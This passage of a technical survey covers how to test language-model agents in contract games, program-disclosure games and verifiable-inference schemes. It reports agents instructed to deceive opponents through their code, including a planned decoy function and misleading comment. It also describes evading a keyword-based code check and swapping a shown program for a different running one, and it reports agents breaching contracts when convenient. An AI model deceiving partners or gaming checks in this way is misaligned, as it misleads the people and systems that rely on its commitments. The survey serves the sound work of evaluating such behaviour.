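The damage was greater in the version with immediate swaps, where the joint reward on mutually dependent boards was 0.93 without a contract and 0.64 with a natural-language contract.

The judge may have contributed. Wyse and colleagues checked 1,155 moves that the judge approved and found only 3 mistakes, all involving a square near one that the contract covered. But the check left out moves that the judge refused. If it wrongly refused a move that the contract covered, the player would have had to pay for it or stop. A tester could settle this by checking a sample of refusals, or by giving the judge a coded contract while showing the agents only the conversation.

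One published negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1 also shows how badly agents can judge their own position. Neither could finish the board alone, but Blue claimed it could take a longer route without help. Blue may have been bluffing or may have misread the board, but Red believed it and offered an extra green chip as compensation. The game then carried out the contract, which included the extra chip.

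### Who gets the gain

Enforcement makes the parties keep to their terms, but the terms can still be very one-sided. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) showed this in *Get It in Writing* for agents that learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning). In their games, one agent proposes a contract that moves reward between the agents depending on what they do, and the contract takes effect only if every agent accepts. Because the contract changes the rewards directly, an agent can take any action without breaching it.

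Their first example is the shipping game with 3 subtracted from every payoff. A party that withholds must pay 1.5 to a party that ships. Before the subtraction, each party then gets 2 if both ship, 1.5 if only one does and 1 if neither does, so each is better off shipping.

The proposer can also ask for a payment on signing. If the hospital proposes this contract and asks the clinic for 1 point to sign it, the clinic ends up with 2 − 1 = 1, exactly what it would have had without a contract. The hospital gets 2 + 1 = 3. In general, the most a proposer can get is

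best joint payoff − what the others would get without a contract,

which here is 4 − 1 = 3. Christoffersen and colleagues prove that when a single agent makes the offer and can choose from a wide enough range of contracts, every subgame perfect equilibrium gives the highest possible joint payoff. In those equilibria, the proposer takes all of the gain. (The proof seems to need the further assumption that agents accept any offer that benefits them, since universal refusal could otherwise be an equilibrium here too.)

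The guarantee can fail if several agents can propose contracts. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest that a designer who wants fair outcomes should limit the size of transfers, though this may lower the joint payoff. A tester who allows only one proposer and reports only the joint payoff could therefore record a perfect result for a contract that benefits only the proposer.

In the experiments, groups of two, four or eight agents played five games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river, and cleaning earns nothing by itself. A contract lets the agents reward one another for each piece of waste removed. Agents that could only make voluntary gifts did much worse in most of the games, because a gift commits nobody to anything. Ordinary training worked with contracts in the simple games but not in the larger versions of Cleanup, where the agents had to practise under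 randomly chosen contracts before learning which ones to propose or accept.

The proposer also has an advantage in CT-Bench, but a smaller one. Red, which always opens the negotiation, secured about 60% of the points promised in points contracts even on boards where neither player was stronger. On the asymmetric boards, where Red was stronger, in 39% of cases only one player stood to receive any points, rising to 74% for the two Qwen models. When GPT-4.1 played Red on these boards, it negotiated a net 12.9 points if the players could see each other's position and chips, but only 5.1 if they couldn't.

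However, an unequal contract doesn't always give most of the gain to the player it favors. In one example, Blue needed a single red chip and Red needed no help. Red asked for 20 points, the most the rules allow, and settled for 18, with nothing promised in return. If both players take six-step routes, Red finishes with 83 points instead of the 70 it would get alone, and Blue finishes with 57 instead of 0. Blue therefore gets more than four-fifths of the combined gain.

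Coded contracts favoured the weaker player even more clearly. On the asymmetric boards, they raised Blue's average reward by 68% but did not significantly change Red's. In about half of these contracts, the two players covered the same number of squares for each other, although only Blue needed help. With contracts, both players did better than they could have done alone on only 6% of these boards, and without contracts this never happened. Red's agent therefore negotiated poorly for its owner, even when the joint reward was high.

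*CoopEval* reports a more extreme case in the public goods game with contracts. The six models averaged 1.44, close to the 1.5 each would earn if everyone cooperated. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85, less than the 1 it would have earned if everyone had defected, while the other five averaged 1.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Its average varied widely over the three repetitions, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Even so, the joint score of 0.88 did not show that one model lost while the others gained.

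### Fees, errors, renegotiation and hostile parties

Contracts are free in both test suites, so agents have little reason to turn down a useless one. GPT-4.1 signed a points contract on every board, including the 20 where both players could finish alone and no contract could have left both better off. If signing had taken 2 points from each player, the pair would have lost 4 points on each of those boards. The high signing rates therefore don't show whether an agent can tell if a contract is worth giving something up for.

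Perfect enforcement also gives agents no reason to keep payments small. One contract in *CoopEval*'s sample prompts awards 18 points for cooperating. If everyone cooperates, these payments cancel, so the amount doesn't matter. But if the enforcer mistakes one cooperator for a defector, that agent pays for the others' awards and receives none. Similarly, a player in CT-Bench scores zero if it can't supply a chip promised in a coded contract, so an honest player could lose about 70 points because of a single false report of a missing chip.

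Neither suite lets the parties change a contract once they have signed it. In CT-Bench, contracts usually covered too few squares, and the agents could make only unenforced promises about the rest. A tester could let them reopen the contract halfway across the board and see whether they fill the gaps or demand more from a partner that can no longer turn back. Wyse and colleagues list renegotiation as future work, along with variations in enforcement, penalties and the cost of making a contract.

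All the agents in both suites try to raise their own score, and none gains when a deal fails. No agent offers a bribe, votes under several identities or tries to mislead the judge. The natural-language judge would be an obvious target, because it decides each move by reading text that the players wrote. It made three mistakes in 1,155 approvals, in games where no player had instructions to deceive it.

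## Testing commitments made by showing one's program

An agent can also commit without a contract or a mediator, by handing its decision to a program and showing that program to the other party. Suppose the hospital and the clinic each submit a program that will decide whether to ship, and each program can read the other's text before it acts. The hospital might submit this one, called Match:

```
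Match(other_text):
    if other_text is identical to my_text:
        ship
    otherwise:
        withhold
```

If the clinic submits an exact copy of Match, the two texts are identical, so both programs ship and each party gets 2. If the clinic submits a program that always withholds, the texts differ, so Match withholds too and each party gets 1. Any program other than a copy gets the clinic at most 1, and the same is true for the hospital. So when both submit Match, neither can gain by changing only its own program. Moshe Tennenholtz named this a program equilibrium in 2004. Two programs that always withhold also form a program equilibrium, so visible programs make cooperation possible but don't guarantee it.

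Match is fragile because one extra space in the clinic's copy stops both sides from shipping. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) analyse a sturdier program that cooperates only if it finds a proof, no longer than a set limit, that the other program will cooperate with it. No such proof exists for a program that always withholds, so the sturdier program withholds from it too.

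Two copies of the program both ship if the limit on their proof search is high enough, although the reasoning looks circular because each ships only if it can first prove that the other will. If there were a short enough proof that both copies ship, both would find it and ship, so it would be true that both ship. The logician Martin Löb proved that a formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. The copies can therefore find a proof that both ship.

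Duclaux and colleagues worked out these outcomes mathematically because searching for the proofs would take too long to be practical. A language model can instead read a program and predict what it will do, which is quick, but the prediction can be wrong.

### What language models do when they exchange code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested how well models read such programs. They took 239 published strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked 12 models whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the code had no comments or descriptive class names, and 84% of the time when random strings replaced almost every name. Models did worse on strategies that involve chance. The test used only one fixed partner, so a high score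 doesn't show that a model can predict a program that reacts to its own code.

In the main experiment, agents built on Kimi-K2 wrote programs that played two games against each other. The first was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The second was the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player earns 1 point for any coin, but the opponent loses 2 points if the coin is the opponent's colour.

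Each pairing played ten matches of ten stages each. At every stage, an agent described a strategy in words and then turned it into a Python program. While writing, it could see all earlier results and the opponent's program from the previous stage, but not the opponent's current program. Its finished program then received the text of that current program and could analyse it during play.

Each agent had one of three objectives. Some only had to maximise their score. Others had to do so as cooperatively as possible, without deceiving or harming the opponent. The third group could mislead the opponent wherever that helped, including through how their code looked.

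All three types of agent tended to earn most against the cooperative agents, which points to moderate exploitation, but the deceptive agents didn't substantially outperform their opponents. A GPT-4o judge classified how each program responded to the opponent's previous one. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences and sometimes copied the opponent's logic, while deceptive agents most often tried to exploit a weakness. Only the deceptive agents regularly used feints, meaning code written mainly to mislead.

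One deceptive agent in the Coin Game noticed that its opponent followed a fixed greedy rule. It planned to simulate that rule one move ahead and to disguise this with an unused decoy function and a comment calling the program a slightly improved greedy heuristic. The finished program has neither the decoy nor the comment, and anyone who reads it can see the simulation. The instructions for writing the code prohibited comments, which may be why the deception was left out.

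Programs read the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma they also became simpler, as agents settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which repeats the opponent's last move. Much of the later cooperation may therefore have been ordinary reciprocity, which doesn't require visible code. A tester could check this by adding matches in which the programs can't read each other's code, or by using a one-round game, which has no earlier moves to reciprocate.

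Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also applied replicator dynamics to the three types. In the Coin Game, the pure score-maximisers completely replaced the other two types. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population could end up all cooperative or all deceptive, depending on its starting mix. The calculation compares only three prompts given to one model, so it doesn't show that no other program would do better, which a program equilibrium requires.

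In a smaller experiment, pairs of DeepSeek-V3 agents wrote programs meant to cooperate with similar programs, without first agreeing on any text. Over ten runs of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves. After mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. This suggests that models can avoid Match's fragility, although the prompt also recommended tit-for-tat as a fallback, which would produce the same pattern.

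### A task with movement and timing

In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a language model instead of a program to read the other player's code. Their system gives o4-mini the code and asks for the best response, then uses error messages and game results to improve the answer. The two players take turns doing this.

In three small games where both players always receive the same payoff, the programs reached the best outcome almost at once. One of these games gives each player 11 for the best pair of actions but −30 if one player picks the second option instead. Level-Based Foraging was harder, because two agents move around a grid and must load each piece of food at the same time. Some runs came close to the best possible score, but the average was unstable and fell in the later steps, and some programs crashed. The method keeps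 the best pair of programs it has found, which here came from step 16.

Neither agent could gain by letting the other down in any of these tasks, so the results are about understanding code rather than commitment. Lin and colleagues justify full disclosure by pointing to settings where nobody has a reason to deceive, but both parties in the shipping game have one.

### Is the program shown the program that runs?

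The hospital could show Match but run a program that always withholds. If the clinic believed the text and ran the real Match, it would ship and get 0, while the hospital would get 3. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always make such a swap unnoticed, program equilibria in which neither side randomises can produce only the outcomes of the original game's equilibria without randomisation. Here, that means both withhold. A disclosed program is therefore cheap talk unless there is some evidence of what is running.

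A genuine program can also act on false inputs. If the hospital's program ships when the courier's database shows the clinic's parcel as received, the clinic can trigger the shipment by falsifying that entry. Proving that the right program ran doesn't help, because the right program would ship on the false entry. The hospital needs separate evidence about the parcel, such as a receipt signed by the courier.

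When the program is a language model, proof of identity isn't enough either, because nobody can predict the model's behaviour by reading its parameters. A partner can at most test the model beforehand and then check that the same model handles the deal. Duclaux and colleagues point out that such tests deter bad behaviour only if the agent can't tell them from real dealings.

### What checking costs

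Short programs with public inputs are easy to check because both parties can run them and compare the results. Private data and large models make checking harder.

To use cryptographic proofs, the agent's owner publishes a fingerprint of the model, then attaches to each answer a file proving that this model produced it from a given input. In 2023, Sun and colleagues cited a 10- to 20-fold overhead for networks the size of GPT-2. That looks low beside *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), which reports about 104 seconds to prove a 16-token run of the smallest GPT-2 on 32 processor threads. Such a machine completes the run itself, about 4 billion arithmetic operations, in a fraction of a second.

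Newer systems handle much larger models. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proved a 4,096-token run of Qwen2.5-32B, which has over 200 times as many parameters, in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. A request of that length cost 6.4 cents to prove, and a 16,384-token run took 398 seconds. Proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as the computation.

The proof covers a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic, and this version's most likely next token differs from the original's about 14% of the time. Solberg also warns that each proof reveals a little about the model, so about 20,000 proofs would expose private parameters. FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that Solberg describes, hides the parameters and produces much smaller proofs. But by default each proof checks only one token, and the system doesn't check whether the model's random choices were fair.

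**Trusted hardware** runs the program in a sealed part of a processor, which signs a statement of what it is running. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), this is fast but requires trust in the chip maker and in the design of the sealed area. If either proves unreliable, an owner could pass off one program as another.

Audits check a computation after it has run. Several parties can rerun a disputed computation, which works if at least one of them is honest and all of them can reproduce the arithmetic exactly. Another method, which needs less computation, is to record the model's internal values and reveal a few of them on request. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 5.8 milliseconds to lock in such a record for Llama-2-7B, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof by an older system, zkLLM. The newer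 method is faster because it replaces cryptographic guarantees with the assumption that different computations leave distinguishable traces.

| | Cost | Delay | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full proof (Solberg) | 41 to 50 times the computation | 92.5 seconds to prove, 19 to check | 141 MB file, gradual leak of parameters |
| Trusted hardware | Low | Little | Chip maker, flaws in the sealed area |
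| Rerunning a disputed deal | One more run per checker | Result comes after the deal | Checkers need the model and matching arithmetic |
| Revealing recorded values | Milliseconds | Short, once someone asks | Weaker guarantee |

An audit can't stop a false program from acting, so it must be backed by a penalty. A full proof takes ninety seconds, so it can arrive before anyone ships an order of sensor kits, but it is too slow for deals that agents must close within a second.

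### A test with false programs

A tester can measure whether agents check programs sensibly by making a known share s of them false. Suppose the agent under test acts for the hospital and chooses between two programs, "ship" and "withhold". The tester always shows the clinic the hospital's real choice. The clinic discloses a program that ships only if the hospital's does. A genuine clinic runs that program, while a false one always withholds. Before choosing, the hospital may pay v to find out which kind it faces. Its average payoffs are

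- 2(1 − s) for trusting the clinic and shipping
- 1 for withholding
- 2 − s − v for checking, then shipping only to a genuine clinic.

Checking is the best choice when v is less than both s and 1 − s. If nearly all programs are genuine, the hospital should trust them, and if nearly all are false, it should withhold without paying to check. At a price of 0.2:

| Share of false programs | Trust | Withhold | Check | Best choice |
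|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 1 | 1.7 | trust |
| 30% | 1.4 | 1 | 1.5 | check |
| 60% | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | check |
| 90% | 0.2 | 1 | 0.9 | withhold |

As with signing, the tester should report separately how often the agent checks when it should and when it shouldn't, along with the payoff lost through each kind of mistake. An agent that always checks would look careful in a test that used only the middle two rows. The tester should state the share of false programs in some runs and let the agent infer it from earlier deals in others, as with the enforcement probability.

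The check itself can be unreliable. If it misses half of the false programs, and 30% of programs are false, checking yields 1.35, which is less than the 1.4 from trusting. In other runs, every program can be genuine while some delivery records are false. Verifying a record has a separate price, and an agent that pays to verify the program instead won't detect the false records.

The tester should also try many levels of disclosure, because cooperation may collapse suddenly. Duclaux and colleagues varied how much eight simple programs could learn about one another. When the programs cooperated only if they were at least 80% sure that their partner was suitable, removing 47% of the uncertainty about who the partner was produced no cooperation, but removing 48% led every simulated population to cooperate fully. The threshold would differ for other programs, but a test with only two or three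 levels could miss a jump like this.

At current prices, cost would rarely be a good reason to skip the check in a deal as large as the sensor order. The hospital loses $2,000 if the clinic's program is false, so a 6.4-cent proof is worth buying if more than about one program in 31,000 is false. Even if the negotiation required 50 proofs, that threshold would be about one in 600.

### Privacy and one-sided simulation

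An agent that shows its program can reveal more than its commitment requires. If the clinic's program accepts any split of the $2,000 saving that leaves the clinic at least $100, the hospital can read that limit and offer $100. A zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing except that a claim is true, could in principle show that the program will pay on delivery without revealing the limit. Sun and colleagues note that agents can also avoid disclosure by inferring a partner's strategy from its past behaviour, but they may lose some of the gains from coordination.

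Hiding the text doesn't protect the clinic if the hospital can run the program as often as it likes. The hospital can try $1,000, then $900, and so on until the program refuses. Sun and colleagues observe that this kind of simulation encourages cooperation but gives an advantage to whoever runs it, and that the block producers who order blockchain transactions already have this advantage. Simulation also helps an agent get past a superficial check. The prompt for the DeepSeek-V3 programs suggested counting how often "COOPERATE" and "DEFECT" appear in the opponent's code. An opponent that could test its drafts against such a program could add "COOPERATE" until it passed, and then defect.

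Being simulated can be an advantage, however, for the party that fixes its program first. If the clinic's program accepts nothing below $1,500 and the clinic can't change it, the hospital will discover by simulating it that no lower offer works, and will do best by paying $1,500.

To measure these effects, a tester can run the same negotiation when neither side can simulate the other, when only the hospital can, when only the clinic can, and when both can. The tester should also limit and vary the number of trial runs, since an agent learns less from three than from a thousand. Each party's share of the gain matters more here than the joint payoff, which is $2,000 whether the clinic gets $100 or $1,500.

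## Making enforcement costly, late or mistaken

A tester can take a game from *CoopEval* or CT-Bench, keep the same agents and add faults to the enforcement. It's best to test each fault alone before combining them, because two faults can partly cancel each other out.

### One fault at a time

The table starts from the worked example (c = 0.2, F = 4, p = 0.5 and q = 0.05), where a self-interested agent should sign the contract and keep it. Each row changes one thing and assumes the partner keeps the contract.

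| Fault | How to add it | Where the best choice changes |
|---|---|---|
| Signing fee | Raise c, and charge it as soon as both parties sign | Refuse above 0.8 |
| Missed breaches | Lower p | Break below 0.3 |
| Wrongful penalties | Raise q | Refuse above 0.2 |
| Small deposit | Lower F | Break below about 2.2 |
| Complaint fee | Investigate only if a party pays to complain, and give that party the penalty | Break once the fee exceeds 2 |
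| Late penalty | Collect the penalty some rounds later, if the parties are still dealing | Break at a delay of three rounds |

A complaint fee can improve the contract. Suppose a complaint succeeds 50% of the time against a party that withheld its item and 5% of the time against a party that shipped. A real victim then collects 2 on average by complaining, and a false accuser collects 0.2. A fee between 0.2 and 2 deters false complaints while keeping real ones worthwhile, so two honest parties get 1.8 each instead of 1.6.

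If the penalty doesn't go to the victim, a self-interested victim in a one-off deal won't pay even a small fee to enforce the contract, so the contract is no more binding than a promise. *Enforcing compliance with international environmental agreements using a deposit-refund system* (McEvoy, 2025) similarly argues that a treaty's penalty has to be large enough to deter violations and that someone has to be willing to impose it.

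Delaying a penalty matters only if something might prevent its collection. Tewolde and colleagues used a 0.8 chance of another round, so a penalty due in three rounds would have a 51% chance of being collected. That would lower the average extra penalty for a breach from 1.8 to 0.92, which is less than the gain of 1 from breaching. If collection is certain and the agent is instructed to maximise its total score, a delay shouldn't change its behaviour. A deposit solves the problem because the enforcer already holds the money.

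An enforcer that misses half of all breaches at random has the same average p, 0.5, as one that shuts down every other day. But an agent that can see when the second enforcer is down should break its contracts then and keep them the rest of the time. A test with only random misses won't show whether agents do this. For random misses, it helps to draw the outcomes beforehand and reuse them in every condition, so that no agent looks better because the enforcer happened to miss more of its breaches.

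Raising q alone weakens deterrence and also makes the contract less attractive to sign. To separate these effects, the tester can raise p and q together. At p = 0.75 and q = 0.3, the average extra penalty for a breach is still 1.8, so the temptation to breach is the same as before. But keeping the contract now yields only 0.6, so the agent should refuse to sign.

The tester can measure **ambiguous terms** by their effect on p and q. Suppose the contract says "ship promptly" and one party ships after two days. The tester can show that record to a panel of human or model judges and count how many would impose the penalty. If 30% would, the party's q is 0.3, and it should ask for a definite date or refuse the contract. The test must therefore let agents propose new wording. Terms can also be incomplete. *Law in Silico* (2025), a simulation of a society of language-model agents with its own laws,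 uses "enforcement gap" for cases where someone breaks a law that sets no penalty or compensation. An agent should trust a contract with that gap no more than an unenforced promise.

**New names** weaken enforcement when a party keeps its commitments only for fear of losing future business. At p = 0.2, a party that breaches gains 0.4 but loses 2.4 in later deals if the partner never signs with it again. If it can return under a new name for a fee of 0.3, and the partner treats newcomers like anyone else, the breach is still profitable. It also escapes any penalty not yet collected. The tester can set the fee and see whether agents start asking newcomers for larger deposits.

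### A design with twelve cells

Varying one fault at a time misses effects that depend on two numbers together, most obviously p and F, because the average penalty is their product. A factorial design avoids this by running every combination of the chosen values. The design below has twelve cells, combining three values of p, two of F and two of c, with q fixed at 0.05. The payoffs shown assume that c = 0.2 and that the partner keeps its side. At c = 1.2, keeping and breaking each yield 1 less. Refusing always yields 1.

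| p | F | Sign and keep | Sign and break | Best choice at c = 0.2 | Best choice at c = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 1.7 | 2.6 | sign and break | sign and break |
| 0.1 | 4 | 1.6 | 2.4 | sign and break | sign and break |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.8 | sign and break | refuse |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1.6 | 0.8 | **sign and keep** | refuse |
| 0.9 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.0 | **sign and keep** | refuse |
| 0.9 | 4 | 1.6 | −0.8 | **sign and keep** | refuse |

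Once an agent has signed, keeping the contract is rational in six of the twelve cells, which are the last three rows at any fee. Signing with the intention of keeping it is rational in only three cells. If the partner is equally self-interested, the five "sign and break" cells also become refusals.

The only value of p at which doubling the penalty changes whether an agent should keep a signed contract is 0.5. A tester who varied F only at p = 0.1 would conclude that agents don't care about penalties, even though no sensible agent would have reacted to that change. The size of an agent's mistake also matters. Keeping the contract at p = 0.5 and F = 2 forgoes a gain of just 0.1, whereas breaking it in the last row loses 2.4.

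Varying the fee checks the agent's reasoning. An agent that has signed has already paid the fee when it decides whether to ship, so it should behave the same at c = 0.2 and c = 1.2. If it keeps the contract more often when the fee is higher, it is letting a sunk cost influence its decision.

The design needs two controls, one with promises only (no fee and no penalty) and one with perfect enforcement (F = 4, p = 1, c = 0 and q = 0). The tester can then place each of the twelve cells on a scale that runs from the first control's result to the second's.

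#### Runs and budget

Distinguishing a breach rate of 10% from one of 20% takes about 200 independent runs per condition. Each condition therefore needs 200 deals that begin with the contract (or the promise) already in place and 200 in which the agent decides whether to make it. Fourteen conditions of 400 deals come to 5,600 deals per model. Every condition should use the same 200 scenarios. If the fee turns out not to affect whether agents keep the contract, the tester can pool the results for the two fees when measuring breach. That gives 400 signed deals for each pair of p and F, enough to distinguish a breach rate of 10% from one of about 17%.

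Suppose the partner is a script and each deal takes three calls to the model, each with 2,000 tokens of input and 400 of output. (A token is a piece of text, often part of a word.) The whole design then uses about 34 million input tokens and 7 million output tokens. At assumed prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, running it costs about $200 per model.

Testing every combination of faults would be a poor use of a larger budget. Eight faults at two levels each make 256 combinations, which would take more than 100,000 deals. Adding the five faults missing from the worked example (a complaint fee, wrongful penalties, delay, ambiguity and new names) one at a time takes only 2,000 more deals.

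### Stating the odds or making agents learn them

In half the runs, the prompt can state p and q, which tests whether an agent can work out what to do when it knows them. In the other half, the agent should see only the results of earlier deals, because in deployment nobody tells an agent how often a court or an escrow service fails.

The tester must then judge the agent by the enforcement it saw, not by the true value of p. If p is 0.5 and the agent has watched four breaches, there is a 31% chance that the enforcer punished at most one of them. The observed rate is then at most 0.25, below the threshold of 0.3, so an agent that relies on it will break the contract even though its reasoning is sound. After ten breaches, the chance of an observed rate below the threshold falls to about 5%.

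Learning from experience also corrects underestimates of p but not overestimates. An agent that underestimates p breaks contracts, pays the penalties and revises its estimate. One that overestimates p keeps every contract and so never discovers how rarely the enforcer acts. A public record can correct the overestimate only if it includes unpunished breaches, because a list of penalties alone makes the enforcer appear to catch everyone.

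A third version states the current p but varies the history before it. If an agent believes the prompt, it should ignore the history, but the best-known experiment on the subject suggests that people may not.

### When moderate enforcement did worse than weak

In *More Order with Less Law*, Bohnet, Frey and Huck (2001) had 154 people play a contract game for nine rounds. The first mover decided whether to enter a contract, and the second mover then decided whether to perform it. If the second mover broke the contract, a card drawn from a pile determined whether a "court" enforced it.

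| Outcome | First mover | Second mover |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Contract kept | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| Contract broken and enforced | $1.50 | $1.20 |
| Contract broken and not enforced | $0.20 | $2.50 |

Breaking the contract pays on average if p is below 0.77. If p is above 0.23, first movers gain on average by entering a contract even when the other side is certain to break it, because the court compensates them in full. Between those values, cheats gain and first movers have no reason to avoid them. Bohnet and colleagues predicted that such moderate enforcement would "crowd out" honesty over time, because honest players would earn less than cheats. They predicted that weak enforcement would make honesty profitable, because first movers would have to look for trustworthy partners.

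To test this, the researchers set p at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 for three rounds and then at 0.1 for the last six. In five of the six sessions, players met a new partner each round. The table gives the share of contracts that second movers kept in those sessions.

| Session and early p | Kept in rounds 1–3 | Kept in rounds 4–9, all at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley, 0.1 | 1 of 8 | 31 of 38 (82%) |
| Berkeley, 0.5 | 8 of 38 | 11 of 34 (32%) |
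| Berkeley, 0.9 | 36 of 42 | 27 of 52 (52%) |
| Harvard, 0.1 | 20 of 33 | 36 of 55 (65%) |
| Harvard, 0.5 | 17 of 40 | 28 of 32 (88%) |

The Berkeley sessions fit the prediction well. Players who had started under moderate enforcement later kept far fewer contracts than those who had known only weak enforcement. The Harvard sessions showed the opposite. A regression controlling for university and the previous round's behaviour found a significant effect in the predicted direction, but its 312 decisions to keep or break contracts came from only five groups, whose members reacted to one another. The result is a good reason to test a moderate p, but only weak evidence that moderate enforcement generally does harm.

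The mechanism also depends on who receives the penalty. In the shipping game, penalties are forfeited, so a party that signs with a cheat gets no compensation and has a strong reason to be careful. To reproduce the trap, a tester must compensate the victim in full and still leave the cheat better off. Language models don't change their preferences during a test as people might, but a tester can use replicator dynamics to check whether cheats would spread.

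The same eight pairs stayed together throughout the sixth session. In round 8 every pair entered a contract and kept it, even though p was only 0.1, but no pair entered one in round 9, the last round. A test of repeated dealings should therefore vary whether the agents know which round is the last.

#### Belief in the partner

*The Complementarity Between Trust and Contract Enforcement* (Bartling, Fehr and colleagues, 2025) varied enforcement and trust separately. Seven employers and ten workers traded for fifteen periods, and workers could always choose their effort, regardless of the contract. Under weak enforcement, employers could pay less than they had promised, and everyone received a new identity number each period. Medium enforcement made wage promises binding. Strong enforcement also kept identity numbers constant, so employers could reward workers who had performed well. To vary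 trust, the experiment showed employers real decisions from earlier sessions before trading began, in which workers had behaved either well or badly.

Better enforcement raised the gains from trade a lot when employers had seen good behaviour, but little or not at all when they had seen bad behaviour. The benefit of trust faded under medium enforcement, as employers slowly learned that high wages weren't profitable, but lasted almost to the end under strong enforcement, because employers could pay high wages to the workers who had earned them.

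Both manipulations are easy to copy with AI agents. The tester can show an agent a record of strangers acting honestly or dishonestly before the first deal, and can keep or reshuffle the names between deals. A tester who used only records of dishonest strangers might wrongly conclude that better enforcement has no value.

### Deposits and joint rules in groups

With more than two parties, enough of them must pay for enforcement, and each would rather leave that to the others. In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) put people in groups of four for 20 rounds. Each player received 20 points per round and could keep them or put them into a pool. In one version, every point in the pool paid 0.4 points to each of the four players. Before contributing, players said whether they were willing to be bound by a rule that made them contribute everything. The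 volunteers then voted, and the rule took effect only if all of them agreed. The rule cost 2 points, shared among its members.

If all four joined, each got 0.4 × 80 − 0.5 = 31.5. If only three joined, each of them got 23.3, more than the 20 they would have had if nobody contributed, while the outsider got 44. Yet when exactly three had volunteered, they adopted the rule only 23% of the time, compared with 69% when all four had. Kosfeld and colleagues attribute this to fairness. Because the groups stayed together, players may also have rejected three-member rules to press the fourth player to join. The share of adopted rules that covered all four players rose from 70% in the first five rounds to 86% in the last five.

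The rule in that experiment bound its members automatically. An extra treatment with 52 people let members withhold their points and pay a penalty, though enforcement was still certain. Apart from slower learning, the results did not differ significantly. McEvoy (2008), however, reports that members contributed less to the public good when they could break their commitments and had to finance enforcement themselves, partly because many broke their commitments and partly because the cost of enforcement raised the number of members needed to make an agreement worthwhile.

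Deposits avoid the need for a strong enforcer. *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2013) tested a scheme in which players who joined an agreement paid a deposit and got it back if they contributed. The scheme was almost fully efficient when everyone had to join. It worked far less well, and sometimes made matters worse, when an agreement needed only some of the players.

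*Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2017) found that deposits too small to deter a breach still raised contributions, and suggests that the deposits served as a coordination device. Perhaps paying one showed the others that a player meant to cooperate. A tester of AI agents can set F at 0.8 with certain enforcement, so that an agent still gains 0.2 by breaching. Agents that keep the contract anyway may be responding to the forfeit or to the act of paying. If they behave the same after paying 0.8 as a non-refundable fee, the forfeit doesn't explain their behavior.

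Deposits could also prevent cooperation from collapsing in the last round. *Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that players in a game with a known end can sustain cooperation by leaving deposits with a neutral intermediary during the game. The intermediary returns the money at the end but keeps it if a player deviates. Each payment is voluntary and in the player's own interest. Only the intermediary has to be trustworthy, so a test would introduce errors there, by having it miss breaches or wrongly keep deposits.

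### What language models do when contracts can fail

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) comes closest to testing language models under real contractual uncertainty. Its agents negotiate contracts that run over time and can't cover everything that might happen, then decide whether to carry them out. They broke contracts when that was convenient, although keeping them would have secured the gains from trade. They also drafted poorly, getting less value from their contracts than a simple rule that makes gradual concessions and leaving out the "if this happens" clauses that ordinary language makes easy to write.

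Agents breached less when the prompt forbade it or when they had the prospect of further dealings, but often at a substantial loss of value. The paper concludes that agents will need real institutional incentives. The twelve-cell design could test that claim by running each value of p with and without the prohibition. If the prohibition changes behavior only where breach is profitable, it is acting as a penalty would. If it also makes agents refuse contracts they should sign, that would explain some of the lost value.

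Renegotiation can weaken a contract even when enforcement is sound. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tests a contract meant to protect an investment in a deal. The parties could renegotiate the contract later, and the investment remained exposed. The agents' investment was closer to the theoretical equilibrium than people's.

That paper also cites an experiment by Kirshner and colleagues (2025), in which people in the employer's role often chose to promise a bonus and rely on trust, while language models preferred enforceable incentives. Reasoning models relied on enforceable contracts even more. The human results above are therefore more useful for designing tests of AI agents than for predicting how the agents will behave. A tester can measure the preference directly by offering a choice between a free promise and an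 enforceable contract, then raising the contract's fee. In the worked example, the contract is worth at most 0.8 to an agent that expects defection without it, so an agent that pays more is overvaluing enforcement.

Agents may also build the enforcement themselves. In *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, Marro describes a project with Angelo Huang and Emanuele La Malfa, funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Pairs of language-model agents that didn't trust each other negotiated contracts, wrote them as programs and deployed them on a blockchain. Marro says the resulting systems "cannot be undermined", but gives no figures for how often the contracts worked. The claim is too strong for a deal in physical goods, where the program relies on someone's report of delivery. If 5% of reports wrongly say that a party failed to deliver, q is 0.05 even if the program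 runs correctly.

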